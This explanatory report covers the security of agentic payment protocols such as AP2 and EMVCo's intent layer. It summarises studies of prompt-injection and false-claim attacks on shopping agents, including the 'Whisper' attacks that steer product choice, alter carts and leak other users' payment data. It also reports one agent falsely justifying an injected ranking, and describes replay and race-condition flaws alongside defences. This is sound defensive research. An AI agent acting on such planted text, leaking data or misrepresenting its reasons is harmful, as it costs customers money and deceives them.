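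*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh et al., 2026) reports that AP2 version 0.1 focused on human-present purchases, and that version 0.2 added the full procedure for absent customers and defences against reuse of earlier mandates.

### Treating the agent as a potential attacker

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and requires implementers to treat all language models and agents as potential attackers. The protocol tries to limit the damage through constraints, AP2's term for the limits in an open mandate. If hidden text on a product page leads the shopping agent to a bad choice, the constraints are supposed to keep the worst outcome "strictly bounded".

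The limits on the $120 boots purchase look tight. A manipulated agent can't send the money to an unlisted seller or pay $240, because the credential provider would refuse. The constraint on items is harder to use when the customer hasn't chosen a product. AP2's standard item constraint lists acceptable products by identifier, often the shop's stock code, so it can't express "waterproof boots in size 9". Developers can define new types of constraint, but a company that doesn't recognise a constraint's type must treat the mandate as failing the check.

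If the agent searches first and gives the customer a list of suitable boots to approve, the hidden line could still lead it to include the poor boots, because it would read the sellers' pages before making the list. The trusted surface would show those boots, and a customer who doesn't know the brand might sign. If the mandate has no item constraint, the agent can buy anything the permitted shops sell within the price limit.

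The merchant is also the only party that has to check the item constraint before the sale. The credential provider checks the payment limits and sees a hash in place of the items. A marketplace would probably check honestly, since it has many sellers and a reputation to protect. A small shop run by the seller of the poor boots has an incentive to accept an order that breaks the rule. The customer could then use the signed mandate as evidence in a dispute, but the mandate wouldn't have stopped the payment.

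An attacker could also try to use one open mandate twice. Suppose the agent finds the boots at both permitted shops and signs a closed mandate for each at the same time. Each order is valid on its own, and the customer pays for two pairs. The specification forbids the agent from reusing an open mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the first attempt. Credential providers, networks and processors "may" reject overlapping mandates but don't have to. AP2's security page assigns the duty to prevent reuse to the "non-deterministic portion" of the agent, which is the part an attacker can manipulate. This may be a drafting error, because the implementation guidance suggests that deterministic code should check each closed mandate before the agent's key signs it.

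The documentation defines the amount range in whole cents, but its example has a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. If one program writes $150 as 15,000 cents and another reads that number as dollars, the result is $15,000, 100 times the intended amount.

### Where researchers found gaps

Louck and colleagues examined whether these constraints apply at the points where a manipulated agent can do harm. They found two gaps in version 0.2.

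Google publishes sample shopping agents with AP2. The sample for human-present purchases creates both mandates without constraints, and tests in the accompanying code library confirm that an empty constraint list produces no violations. The sample for human-not-present purchases sets a price range and permitted payees. The format makes constraints optional, so a developer who copies the human-present sample gets mandates that pass verification without the limits that AP2's security argument relies on.

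There is a reasonable case for leaving them out, since the customer is about to approve an exact order and a $140 limit on a $140 payment adds little. But an earlier instruction, such as "nothing over $120", would be useful if the agent later asked for approval of a $140 pair. Without it, the only protection against a bad choice is the customer's attention to the approval screen. It's unclear how many real services have this gap. Aviv and colleagues found no public AP2 deployment when they did their evaluation, so they built their own testbed.

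The other gap is at step 3 of the boot purchase, when the agent requests the customer's payment methods. In the sample code, it does this by calling `get_payment_methods` with an email address. No mandate exists yet, so the request can't be checked against one. A hidden instruction in a product description could tell the agent to supply another customer's email address. If the credential provider answered, the agent would receive descriptions of that person's payment methods, such as "Mastercard ending in 4242". These descriptions aren't enough to make a payment, but disclosing them leaks private data, which the agent could repeat to the shop. The credential provider could prevent this by taking the customer's identity from the logged-in session and ignoring any email address the agent supplies. Louck and colleagues also measured how often such attacks succeed.

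### Four grocery orders and a $300 budget

A customer may want to give an agent standing permission for many purchases. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of an agent that may spend up to $300 a month on groceries and starts with a $70 order. Suppose the next three orders are for $85, $80 and $75:

| Order | Amount | Total so far | Is the order under $300? | Is the total under $300? |
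|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| 1 | $70 | $70 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | $85 | $155 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | $80 | $235 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | $75 | $310 | Yes | No |

Every order is valid by itself. The card works, the shop has done nothing wrong, and $75 is a normal amount for groceries. Only someone who knows about the first three orders can see that the fourth exceeds the budget by $10.

AP2 has a budget constraint for this situation. The company that checks it must keep a running total of the payments made under the mandate and refuse any payment that would take the total over the maximum. This works if the same credential provider handles all four orders, but an open Payment Mandate can permit several payment methods. If the agent pays for orders 1 and 3 through one credential provider and orders 2 and 4 through another, the first counts $150 and the second $160, so both approve every payment even though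 the customer has spent $310 in total.

The constraint also has no monthly reset. To limit spending to $300 a month, the customer would need to sign a new $300 mandate each month. A single mandate for the year would need a budget of $3,600, which a manipulated agent could spend in January. AP2's rule for the running total also covers only additions. If the customer returned $20 of food after the third order, the fourth should fit the budget, but the rule has no step for subtracting the refund.

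### EMVCo's shared record of intent

EMVCo's September draft, designed for cases like these, proposes "Intent Services", a shared layer where companies involved in a payment can register what the consumer authorised and look it up before, during and after a transaction (EMVCo, 2026). The draft describes the roles, the data fields for registering an authorisation, the information needed to track its current state, and how authorised companies would retrieve the data.

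The customer's permission for the grocery budget would go into the record once. After three orders, the record would show $235 spent and $65 left, whichever cards and shops the agent had used. An issuer could then refuse the fourth order or ask the customer about it. EMVCo's focus on activities after the transaction suggests that the record could also account for the $20 refund.

A shared record could also handle changed or revoked instructions. Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reorders dog food for up to $80 a month, under instructions that the customer might later change or revoke. A signed mandate can't show that the customer has since withdrawn it, and a shop with a copy would still find the signature valid. In a shared record, one entry could mark the mandate as revoked for everyone.

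American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard, UnionPay and Visa jointly own EMVCo, so a final specification could spread widely. But the draft is still a technical consultation, and nobody has to adopt it. Public comments closed on 30 September. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) noted two days later that merchants, issuers and networks don't routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorised, so most of them would have no existing process to build on.

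### Verifiable Intent and the FIDO Alliance

EMVCo says its draft complements existing tools for proving what a consumer authorised, such as Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google* describes it as a tamper-resistant record that links the consumer's identity, the instructions to the agent and the resulting action. Consumers, merchants and issuers can consult the record in a dispute. Mastercard aligned Verifiable Intent with AP2 but intends it to work with other protocols. According to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*, the specification is open and builds on standards from bodies including EMVCo and the FIDO Alliance.

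Opinions differ on whether Verifiable Intent can prevent bad purchases. Louck and colleagues classify it as proof after the event, useful for resolving disputes. An executive at Fiserv, a payments company and partner in the project, told PYMNTS that it would let merchants "proactively reduce fraud". A merchant could check the record before shipping and catch an order that breaks the customer's limits. But Mastercard acknowledges that credentials can be valid and still not match what the customer wanted.

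Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, where two working groups, one on authentication for agents and one on payments, are continuing the specification. EMVCo is also working with FIDO, which could reduce the risk of incompatible standards. For the grocery budget, a sensible division of work could be for an AP2 mandate to prove what the customer signed and an EMVCo record to track what the agent had spent.

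### A new target for attackers

A shared record would need protection. A company that already has the necessary keys can check a signed mandate without contacting a central service, but it would have to consult the shared record to check a running total. Every purchase under a budget would therefore depend on the record being available within the short time a card authorisation allows.

If the service fails after the third grocery order, the issuer can either decline the fourth or fall back on the signed mandate and approve it because $75 is under the $300 limit. Declining would let an attacker stop agents from buying anything by overloading the service. Approving would give an attacker who has manipulated an agent a reason to take the service offline before making the agent overspend. As a compromise, the issuer could approve only small payments during an outage and add them to the total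 afterwards, which would cap the excess without blocking every order.

The record would also hold more private information than any single mandate. AP2 lets an agent reveal only the limits that matter for the current purchase, and the merchant and the credential provider normally see different data. A record that tracks a budget across shops could reveal where the customer buys food, how often, and how much they are willing to spend. Sellers could exploit that last detail, since a boot shop that learns of a $150 limit has little reason to offer the boots for $120. AP2 partly avoids this by putting the price limit in the Payment Mandate, though a merchant that processes its own payments would still see it. EMVCo has listed privacy-preserving designs among its task force's first topics. For the groceries, a check of a proposed $75 payment against the record could return "yes" or "no" without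 disclosing the budget or the earlier orders, although a shop that could send many test amounts might still work out the remaining budget.

False entries could do the most damage, because many companies would rely on the same record. A thief who takes over the customer's account could register a $3,000 grocery budget, and every issuer and shop would then treat the larger orders as authorised. Requiring the customer's signature on each new limit would help, as long as the thief can't also operate the trusted surface. A dishonest shop could also report a refund it never paid, which would free up budget for another order. A false purchase entry would use up the budget and block orders from honest shops. The service could reduce both risks by accepting a purchase or refund only if it matches the card network's own records.

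## The Whisper experiments on product text and agent purchases

AP2 relies on signed limits to contain the damage from prompt injection. Two research groups have measured how easily planted text can manipulate shopping agents built on AP2, and both call their attacks "Whispers".

### One shopping task and ten trials

Debi and Zhu (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, ran the earlier and much smaller test. They built a shopping agent with AP2 and always gave it the same task, finding a new pair of basketball shoes. Every agent in the system, including the merchant's, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

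The Branded Whisper attack added a false claim of a brand partnership to the description of one pair of shoes, along with an instruction for the merchant's agent to rank that pair first. The agent did so in all ten trials, although other shoes suited the request better. It justified the ranking by falsely claiming that the pair best matched the user's needs, so asking it for its reasons wouldn't have exposed the attack.

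In the Vault Whisper attack, a dishonest user types a malicious prompt to get someone else's data. The agent that manages payment credentials returned another (fictional) user's data in two of ten trials.

Ten trials can show that an attack is possible but give only a rough idea of how often it works. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the results, is 72% to 100% for ten successes in ten and 6% to 51% for two in ten. These ranges apply only to one model, one request and one wording. Debi and Zhu also ran ten trials without an attack and recorded no successes, so chance doesn't explain the ranking result.

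Much larger tests are feasible. *APort Vault* (2026) describes a public contest in which people made 4,371 attempts to get money out of an AI bank agent. The researchers then replayed those attempts on 14 models.

### Three attacks on AP2's sample code

Louck and colleagues, who found the missing limits in AP2's sample agent, ran a bigger set of experiments in September 2026. The core of their benchmark, AP2-WhisperBench, has 390 attack scenarios and 1,050 harmless ones. They ran it against Google's unmodified sample code for AP2 version 0.2, with 51 fictional users in the wallet.

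The attacker in these tests is a merchant. It writes the product text, chooses the order in which its products appear, and signs its own carts. It can't change the customer's request, the wallet, the model or the agent's instructions. A seller on a large marketplace would have less power, because the marketplace would normally sign the cart, but two of the three attacks need only the product text.

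In this version of Vault Whisper, the product text tells the agent to look up another person's payment methods by email address. Branded Whisper tells the agent to change the purchase, for example by adding an item, raising a price or sending the payment elsewhere. Selection Whisper replaces the instruction with a false claim about the products, for example that the cheaper boots are no longer available and a more expensive pair has replaced them.

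| Attack | What it corrupts | Model | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Vault Whisper | The credential lookup | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45 of 50 (90%) | 79–96% |
| Branded Whisper | The signed cart | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28 of 50 (56%) | 42–69% |
| Selection Whisper | The choice of product | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 66 of 90 (73.3%) | 63–81% |

These rates can't be used to rank the attacks, because the last one was measured on a newer model. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the default in AP2's sample agents, Selection Whisper succeeded in 23.3% of trials. It succeeded about three times as often on the newer model, which replaces that default.

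The researchers also counted success at different points. Vault Whisper succeeded if the agent queried the wallet with someone else's address, Branded Whisper if the signed cart differed from the listing, and Selection Whisper if the agent recommended the more expensive product. No real customers took part, so the rates don't measure how many people would have noticed the problem on the approval screen.

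The researchers revised the wording of their attacks twice while keeping the model and the scoring the same. Vault Whisper's success rate rose from 32% to 60% and then 90%, and Branded Whisper's from 14% to 34% and then 56%. A developer who had tested only the first wording would have underestimated both attacks. The final rates show what a persistent attacker can achieve, not how well a typical line of hidden text works. Such persistence costs little, since the sample code is public and running the 1,440 core scenarios across eight models cost the researchers $7.35.

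Google accepted the Vault Whisper report as a moderate-severity bug and assigned an engineer to it. The sample code still had the problem when Louck and colleagues wrote their paper.

### Why a false claim works where an instruction fails

Training a model to ignore instructions in web content does little against a claim that the $110 boots have been discontinued, because the claim isn't an instruction. The agent needs information about stock, sizes and replacements to do its job, and if the claim were true, recommending the $140 pair could be the right answer. The model reasons sensibly from a false premise, and a filter that searches for instructions finds nothing to remove.

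Louck and colleagues tested this by promoting the same kind of product with either an instruction or a claim. Anthropic's recent Opus models followed the instruction in about 4% of 90 scenarios, while xAI's Grok models followed it in more than half. The claim succeeded in 71.8% of trials across 27 models from six organisations.

The two figures cover different sets of models, so the contrast between them is less clear than it looks. A comparison within a single model is more informative. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the instruction in 7 of 90 scenarios (8%) and acted on the claim in 9 of 32 (28%), but the scenarios differed, so the researchers treat this only as a sign of the direction. Claims were less effective than instructions against Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which altered the cart in 56% of Branded Whisper trials but acted on the false claim in only 23.3% of Selection Whisper trials. Claims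 are probably most useful against models that have learned to refuse instructions.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern outside shopping. Against well-defended agents, injected instructions worked in at most 0.7% of trials, while false data that looked as if it came from a trusted source worked in up to 50%. The attack forges the data's origin, such as an email's sender, whereas a merchant using Selection Whisper lies in its own listing. In both cases, the defence separates instructions from data but doesn't check whether the data is true.

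A sales claim can influence an agent's choice without being false. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, matched pairs of products on price, rating and specifications, then added an ordinary sales claim to one of them, such as one about its popularity. They then raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. For each of six types of claim, agents chose the product with the claim at least 95% of the time at equal prices, but the premium that cancelled the effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or about $2 to $30 on $140 boots. Most of the models were from the GPT-4o generation, so the amounts may be different now. But the method shows a weakness in success rates, including those in the Whisper tests, because two claims can succeed equally often and still differ greatly in how much extra the customer pays.

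Warning the agent may not help much. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) reports that, in a test of how agents choose among software tools, a warning in the system prompt changed the behaviour of only one model in five. The agents also gave checkable claims no more weight than empty praise.

### Which models resisted

Louck and colleagues ran Selection Whisper on 17 Google models, and its success rate ranged from 23.3% to 73.3%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 recommended the promoted product in 41.1% of trials, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did so in 1.2%, with an interval of 0.2% to 6.5%. In the smaller test of false claims, which used 32 scenarios per model, Claude Opus 5 never acted on the claim and Moonshot's Kimi K3 acted on it once.

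The researchers overstate their results when they head this part of their paper "No model and no framework escapes", but they are right that a bigger or more expensive model isn't necessarily safer. The claim worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 61.9% of trials and on a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro in 67.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro initially appeared to resist every attack only because the test's length limit cut off its replies before they named a product.

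Vault Whisper results varied even more across the eight models, each tested in 20 trials. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 never leaked another user's payment method, while Mistral Large 3 leaked one in every trial. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 leaked in 5% of trials and its Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 95%, so the developer's name doesn't reliably predict whether a model will leak either.

Claude Opus 5 resisted by treating the merchant's claim as something to verify. It declined to recommend the unfamiliar product, checked availability with the merchant, or suggested a third option. Declining or suggesting a third option seems safer than asking the merchant, because a merchant that lied in its listing can repeat the lie to the agent.

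An agent can also be misled when it checks a claim against other sources. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (Davidson, Šakota et al., 2026) studies an attack in which a listing truthfully says that the product doesn't contain a substance the attacker has invented. The attacker also publishes web pages that link the substance to disease. An agent that looks it up finds those pages and rates every competing product lower if its listing doesn't make the same claim.

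The tests covered beauty products, supplements, jobs and rental homes, with seven options in each list. Claude models, including Opus 4.8, and Gemini 3.1 Pro were vulnerable in most categories. GPT-5.4 usually ignored the claim or treated it as clumsy writing. This is almost the reverse of the Selection Whisper result, where the Claude model did much better than the OpenAI one. The two studies used different model versions, so they don't conflict, but together they suggest that a model that resists one kind of false claim may still be vulnerable to another.

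Davidson and colleagues found that the models often searched for the invented substance without being prompted to. The researchers supplied the search results themselves, so they didn't show that planted pages would appear in a real search. When asked directly whether the substances and the stories about them were real, most models almost always recognised them as fake. During the ranking task, however, Claude Opus 4.8 identified the manipulation in at most 10% of its explanations, and in one case it called the information fabricated but still promoted the product.

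The models were poor at distinguishing the invented concepts from real ones that had appeared since February 2026, after most of their training data ended. An agent that distrusted everything unfamiliar would reject both and miss genuine safety warnings.

### Pasted and fetched text in Google's assistant

Louck and colleagues tried Selection Whisper on Google's consumer assistant because a finished product may have protections that its model lacks when developers use it directly. When they pasted the text into the chat, the assistant rejected the claim and recommended the cheaper item in all eight trials.

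They then put the same text on an ordinary web page and had the assistant fetch it. This time it recommended the more expensive item in all 12 trials. Weaker versions of the claim also worked. A statement about the cheaper item's stock changed the recommendation in 7 of 12 trials, and a statement that the cheaper item was too small changed it in 11. On an otherwise identical page without the claim, the assistant never recommended the more expensive item.

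The researchers conclude that a filter protects the chat but not the pages the assistant retrieves. Because they tested the system from the outside, they can't rule out that the model itself is less likely to act on pasted text. Either way, testers who paste suspicious text into the chat would miss the problem, because a shopping agent gets product information by retrieving pages.

Paying for a better model didn't help much, as the premium version still followed the claim in 11 of 13 trials. In one of the other two, it correctly identified the page as a test of prompt injection, so it could recognise the attack but rarely did. With only 8 to 13 trials in each condition, the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap between 0 of 12 and 12 of 12 is much too large to be chance. The assistant only recommended products in these tests and didn't buy them.

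### What AP2's payee and amount limits stop

The main experiments used AP2's human-present sample agent, which sets no limits. The sample agent for absent customers has a payee list and a maximum amount. Louck and colleagues also tested whether these two limits would have stopped attacks that had already succeeded on the 27 models. In these attacks, the merchant presented a changed price, payee or basket as a fact about the transaction.

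| Result of the attack | Successful attacks | Effect of AP2's limits |
|---|---:|---|
| Payment goes to another merchant | 634 | The payee list rejects all of them |
| The price rises from $349 to $401.35 | 534 | A limit at the requested price rejects all of them |
| The cart contains an unrequested add-on | 597 | The amount limit accepts all of them |
| The agent picks a more expensive product | 567 | A tight limit rejects all of them, but a generous one doesn't |

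This is good evidence for setting the limits, because they work however persuasive the merchant's text is. They don't stop the add-ons, since the total stayed at the displayed price. An item limit wouldn't reliably help, because the merchant checks it and here the merchant is the attacker.

The researchers applied the limits to recorded results and did not run the absent-customer agent live. They leave live testing of its resistance to Selection Whisper for future work.

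An attacker might also tamper with the limits before the customer signs them. Aviv and colleagues demonstrated this with a customer who wants a camera for at most $50. The merchant writes in its catalogue that the purchase may need up to $80 of headroom and that the checkout will determine the payee. The agent drafts a mandate with an $80 maximum and no payee list, and the customer accepts the explanation and signs. The merchant then charges $80 for the same camera.

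The demonstration depends on an earlier change that weakened the agent's check on such deviations, and on the merchant controlling a tool that supplies the quote. Aviv and colleagues give no success rate. They recommend that the trusted surface reject any maximum above the customer's stated limit. Ordinary code can do this if it receives that limit separately from the agent's draft.

### How A-VIP checks the lookup, the cart and the spending

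Louck and colleagues propose a defence called A-VIP (AP2 Verified-Intent Protection). It checks what the agent does at each step towards the payment, and mostly avoids judging whether the merchant's text is honest.

A-VIP counters Vault Whisper by stopping the agent from choosing whose payment methods to look up. The agent sends only its session identifier, and the credential provider identifies the user from the login. The provider then returns a single-use token that works only for that session, cart and merchant, and expires within 300 seconds. The researchers acknowledge that a login check alone would prevent the leak, but A-VIP also stops a merchant from reusing the token for another cart. Credential providers and merchants' payment companies would both have to change their systems to adopt this part of A-VIP.

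A-VIP defends against Branded Whisper by comparing the signed cart with what the merchant displayed. Suppose the agent saw the boots at $140 with $8 shipping. Software records the product, price and currency then, and later rejects a cart with boots at $160, a second pair, an unlisted pair of socks or a total other than $148. It also rejects payment to anyone other than the merchant that displayed the boots. These checks caught all seven types of altered cart in the tests. The reported tests produced no false alarms, since the checks use arithmetic and exact matches, but the checks haven't been tried on the messy checkouts of real shops.

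The comparison is reliable only if the record of what was displayed is accurate. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark of merchants' websites, points out that the agent holds the only record of the terms it saw when it decided. A-VIP relies on an honest shopping agent to make that record, whereas AP2 treats every agent as a potential attacker. Ordinary code that the language model can't influence should therefore make the record.

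A-VIP also scans merchants' text for suspicious instructions, but the scanner is its weakest part. It blocked 12% of harmless texts in a stress test of 50. When language models rewrote the attacks to evade it, 79% of the Branded Whisper instructions got through.

None of these checks can detect Selection Whisper, because the cart contains a product that the merchant displayed, at the displayed price. In the test, the structural checks accepted all 68 steered carts. If the customer hasn't set a budget, A-VIP therefore asks for confirmation whenever the agent picks something more expensive than the cheapest product that meets the request. This rule flagged all 68 carts, which was almost guaranteed because every attack promoted a more expensive product.

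The rule also interrupts some honest purchases. In a test of 24 legitimate requests for which a more expensive product was the right choice, A-VIP asked for confirmation in all 16 without a stated budget and in none of the 8 with one.

Confirmation doesn't block the purchase. A customer who asks why the agent chose the more expensive boots may be told that the cheaper pair is discontinued, because the agent is repeating the merchant's false claim. If the customer is away, the agent would have to wait for an answer. The rule also misses attacks that promote the cheapest product, such as a poor pair of boots that costs slightly less than a good pair.

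Louck and colleagues argue that stating a budget removes the unnecessary prompts without weakening the protection. But it seems to weaken the protection unless the budget is tight. Suppose the customer asks for boots under $150, and a suitable pair costs $110. If a false claim leads the agent to a $140 pair instead, the purchase is within the budget, so A-VIP doesn't prompt the customer to confirm it, and the customer pays $30 more than necessary.

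## Protocol flaws that work with any model

Some attacks exploit flaws in the software around the model, such as a shop's system that lets one approved payment go through twice. Louck (2026), in *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, calls these attacks structural. They can succeed with certainty whatever model the agent runs. The success of a semantic attack, such as a hidden line in a product description, depends on the model, so a customer can reduce the risk from false product claims by choosing an agent with a more resistant model.

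Some attacks need both a software flaw and a model that acts on false information. CoralOS, a server that coordinates AI agents, downloads descriptions of agents for hire from a marketplace without checking a signature. An attacker who controls the marketplace, or diverts traffic meant for it, can write anything in those descriptions. In Louck's test, a description gave the attacker's wallet as the address for payments. CoralOS accepted the description every time, but not every model used the wallet. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each used it in all 180 trials, GPT-4o used it in 68%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did.

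A software flaw can also let an attacker bypass the model, however well it resists manipulation. The Vault Whisper attack depended on persuading the agent to look up another customer's email address. If the wallet trusts any address it receives, an attacker who can reach the wallet directly can send that address without involving the victim's agent.

### Three platforms and 33 findings

Louck examined CoralOS, Fetch.ai's uAgents (a Python framework for agents that find and message one another), and Google's sample code for AP2 version 0.2.0. The study reports 11 vulnerabilities in CoralOS, 8 in uAgents and 14 in AP2, and sorts them by root cause:

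| Root cause | Findings | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Unsigned content from a registry or marketplace | 3 | uAgents accepts a false web address for another agent |
| Unverified payment destination or identity | 3 | CoralOS accepts a wallet address from a remote server |
| Secrets in places that others can read | 4 | CoralOS writes an agent's secret to its logs |
| A gap between checking and updating a record | 9 | AP2's sample code can redeem one token twice |
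| Missing limits on what a caller may do | 13 | AP2's Python sample lets any caller complete a checkout |

The remaining finding is a chain of three CoralOS flaws. The sixth root cause, manipulation of the model, is semantic and contributes only to the marketplace attack.

Louck reports a 100% success rate "wherever live-measured", but the study's tables show that only 11 findings were tested live, nine on CoralOS and one each on uAgents and AP2. Another uAgents finding follows from the live one, and Louck reproduced one more by running the faulty function. The other 20 are based on code analysis, including 13 of the 14 AP2 findings, though Louck also tested one of those 13 on a reproduction.

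The reproduced flaw is closer to a bug than an attack. When a uAgents program first starts, it generates two random wallet keys, uses one and saves the other. After a restart it loads the saved key, and the owner loses access to any money sent to the wallet it used before the restart.

Louck turned the attacks into a benchmark, AIP-Bench, which is easy to reproduce because it scores them with fixed tests instead of a language model's judgement. For example, a wallet attack succeeds if the attacker's address appears in the payment request. For findings based on code, the test only checks for the vulnerable pattern, which doesn't show that an attacker could exploit it in a working shop.

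### A wallet address from an unverified server

CoralOS can hire an agent that runs on another company's server. Before paying, it requests a wallet address from that server and names it as the beneficiary of an escrow on the Solana blockchain. It accepts any reply that carries a success code, without checking that the wallet belongs to the intended company.

Louck ran this part of CoralOS against a rogue server, and it returned the attacker's address for use in the escrow. The test stopped before any transfer because Louck couldn't get enough free coins on the test network.

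A company that hires out agents must be able to name its own wallet, so a dishonest company that does so is just collecting its fee. The flaw matters most when an attacker impersonates an honest company or breaks into its server, which makes the theft harder than the rogue server suggests. CoralOS also accepted the attacker's wallet through the interface that clients use to start a session.

A company could prevent the substitution by signing its wallet address with a key that it keeps off the web server. Card payments have a similar protection because the acquirer already has a contract with the merchant and doesn't rely on the checkout page to know where to send the money.

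### One token, two payments

AP2's sample code marks each payment token as used or unused. When a shop completes a checkout, the code checks the mark, makes the payment, and updates the mark about 70 lines later. Suppose the customer has approved one $140 payment for the boots, and the shop's server receives the request twice at almost the same moment. The server runs two workers, which are separate copies of the program that share one token file:

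| Step | Worker A | Worker B | Token file |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks the token | | Unused |
| 2 | | Checks the token | Unused |
| 3 | Pays $140 | | Unused |
| 4 | | Pays $140 | Unused |
| 5 | Marks the token as used | | Used |
| 6 | | Marks the token as used | Used |

The customer pays $280 across two payments, but the token file looks the same as it would after one. Checking the approved amount and payee doesn't catch the duplicate either, because both payments match. This can happen without an attacker if an agent gets no reply and retries too soon.

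Louck measured the race on a reproduction of the token file, with 200 trials for each setting. Two workers double-spent in 30% of trials when the gap between check and update was 0.1 milliseconds, and in 57% when it was 2 milliseconds. When Louck synchronised the workers, they double-spent in every trial.

A single worker never accepted the same token twice. It uses Python's asyncio, which switches between requests only at points marked with `await`. The sample code has no `await` between checking the token and marking it as used, so the second request has to wait until the first has marked the token.

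That protection could easily disappear in a real shop. The payment step would have to contact a processor, and an asyncio program would normally `await` the reply. This would let the second request in even with one worker. The gap would probably be much longer than 2 milliseconds, since it would include the whole card authorisation. But a real processor might reject the duplicate, which a test of the token file can't show.

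The standard fix is to check and update the token in a single indivisible (atomic) step. The database marks the token as used only if it is still unused, then reports whether it changed anything. If nothing changed, the worker must refuse to pay. The shop should mark the token as used before the payment and release it only once it knows the payment has failed.

### Budgets and paid web requests

Orders that arrive together can also exceed a spending limit. AP2's budget rule compares the new total with the maximum and adds the amount "after approval". Suppose the customer has spent $235 of a $300 grocery budget, and two $60 orders arrive together. If the credential provider handles them in parallel, both checks can calculate a total of $295 and approve, which brings the real total to $355. CoralOS had a similar race condition in one of its budgets and fixed it in version 1.4.0 by locking the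 budget during each check and deduction.

*Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) reports a related flaw in x402, a protocol for small digital-currency payments on the web. A server quotes a price, and the agent resends its request with a signed payment attached. If the server doesn't record which payments it has accepted, the agent can reuse a payment. On a live service, one payment bought 248 responses. Here the seller bears the loss, whereas in the boots example the customer pays twice.

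Their remedy is for the server to record the payment together with the item it buys, in one atomic step, before delivering anything. The server must also keep this record for longer than it treats the payment as fresh. If it accepted a payment for ten minutes but deleted the record after five, an agent could reuse the payment in the sixth minute.

### Replayed mandates and single-use nonces

In a replay attack, someone sends a valid mandate again. A server that keeps no record of earlier mandates will accept the repeat, even if it handles one request at a time. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in AP2 before version 0.2. The protocol didn't require verifiers to reject a mandate they had already accepted, or to check, when the agent used a mandate, that the request matched the mandate's intended merchant and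 task. An attacker who found a mandate in a debugging log could therefore reuse it at the same shop or another one.

Lan and colleagues, who work at eBay, proposed a gateway that checks every request before it reaches the shop or payment processor:

1. It verifies the mandate's signature and age.
2. It computes a hash of the task, agent, merchant and permitted action, and compares it with the hash in the mandate.
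3. It looks up the mandate's nonce and records it in the same atomic step. If the nonce is already there, it rejects the request.
4. It forwards the request.

When tested alone, the nonce stopped repeats at the same shop, but an attacker could still redirect a mandate before the honest agent had used it. The context hash alone stopped redirection, but repeats at the same shop still worked because their context was correct. Together, these two main checks stopped every attack in the simulation, with an average delay of about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 requests per second.

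The perfect score is unsurprising, because the baseline checked only signatures and expiry and was bound to accept the replays, while the gateway was bound to reject them if its code worked. The useful results are that both checks are necessary and add little delay. The gateway could also reject an honest agent's request if the agent loses the shop's reply and resends the same mandate, because the nonce would already be recorded. Returning the original result would be safer than requiring a new mandate, which could lead to a second purchase.

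Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their gateway can't stop a manipulated agent from using a valid mandate for the wrong purchase.

### What AP2 version 0.2 fixed

Version 0.2 mostly fixed the redirection problem. In AP2's examples, each closed mandate names its intended recipient and contains a nonce. It must also contain a hash that ties it to the open mandate. The shop also checks the approval against the current basket, so an old approval fails if the basket has changed.

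Protection against repeated use, or replay, is less complete. AP2's list of checks for verifiers doesn't include keeping a record of nonces, and Louck counts the missing freshness check as a gap in the specification. Aviv and colleagues still list replay as a medium-severity threat in version 0.2. They score it 6.3 out of 10 for a single shopping agent and 6.7 for a system of several agents, which could present the same authorisation at once.

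Recording nonces also wouldn't stop an agent from signing two different closed mandates under one open mandate, because each has its own nonce. If the open mandate is for a single pair of boots, the credential provider could mark it as used when it releases the payment token. It could then refuse any other closed mandate under it until a receipt shows that the first purchase failed.

An attacker may also be able to make an agent use the old version of the protocol. Aviv and colleagues demonstrated this with a false merchant listing whose protocol address differed from the real one only in having the digit 1 in place of the letter l. Their test agent matched addresses loosely, so it accepted a server that supported only version 0.1, and the newer replay defences no longer applied. Later signature checks still passed. An agent can prevent this by requiring an exact match and abandoning the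 purchase if there isn't one.

### A gateway for several platforms

Louck's own defence, PCAT (Protocol-level Commerce Agent Trust), is also a gateway, but it covers more kinds of flaws. It sits between agents and commerce services and makes five types of check:

- Registries and marketplaces must sign their responses.
- A wallet address must belong to the verified identity that supplies it.
- Suspicious redirects and requests from other websites fail, and secrets in web addresses trigger a warning.
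- Payment checks and updates happen in one atomic step.
- Only approved callers can use sensitive tools, such as the one that completes a checkout.

With PCAT in front of the two workers, the double-spending rate fell to zero. It stayed at zero over 200 trials with four copies of PCAT sharing one database. PCAT also let through all 10,000 harmless requests in Louck's test, although these came from ten prepared categories rather than real shops.

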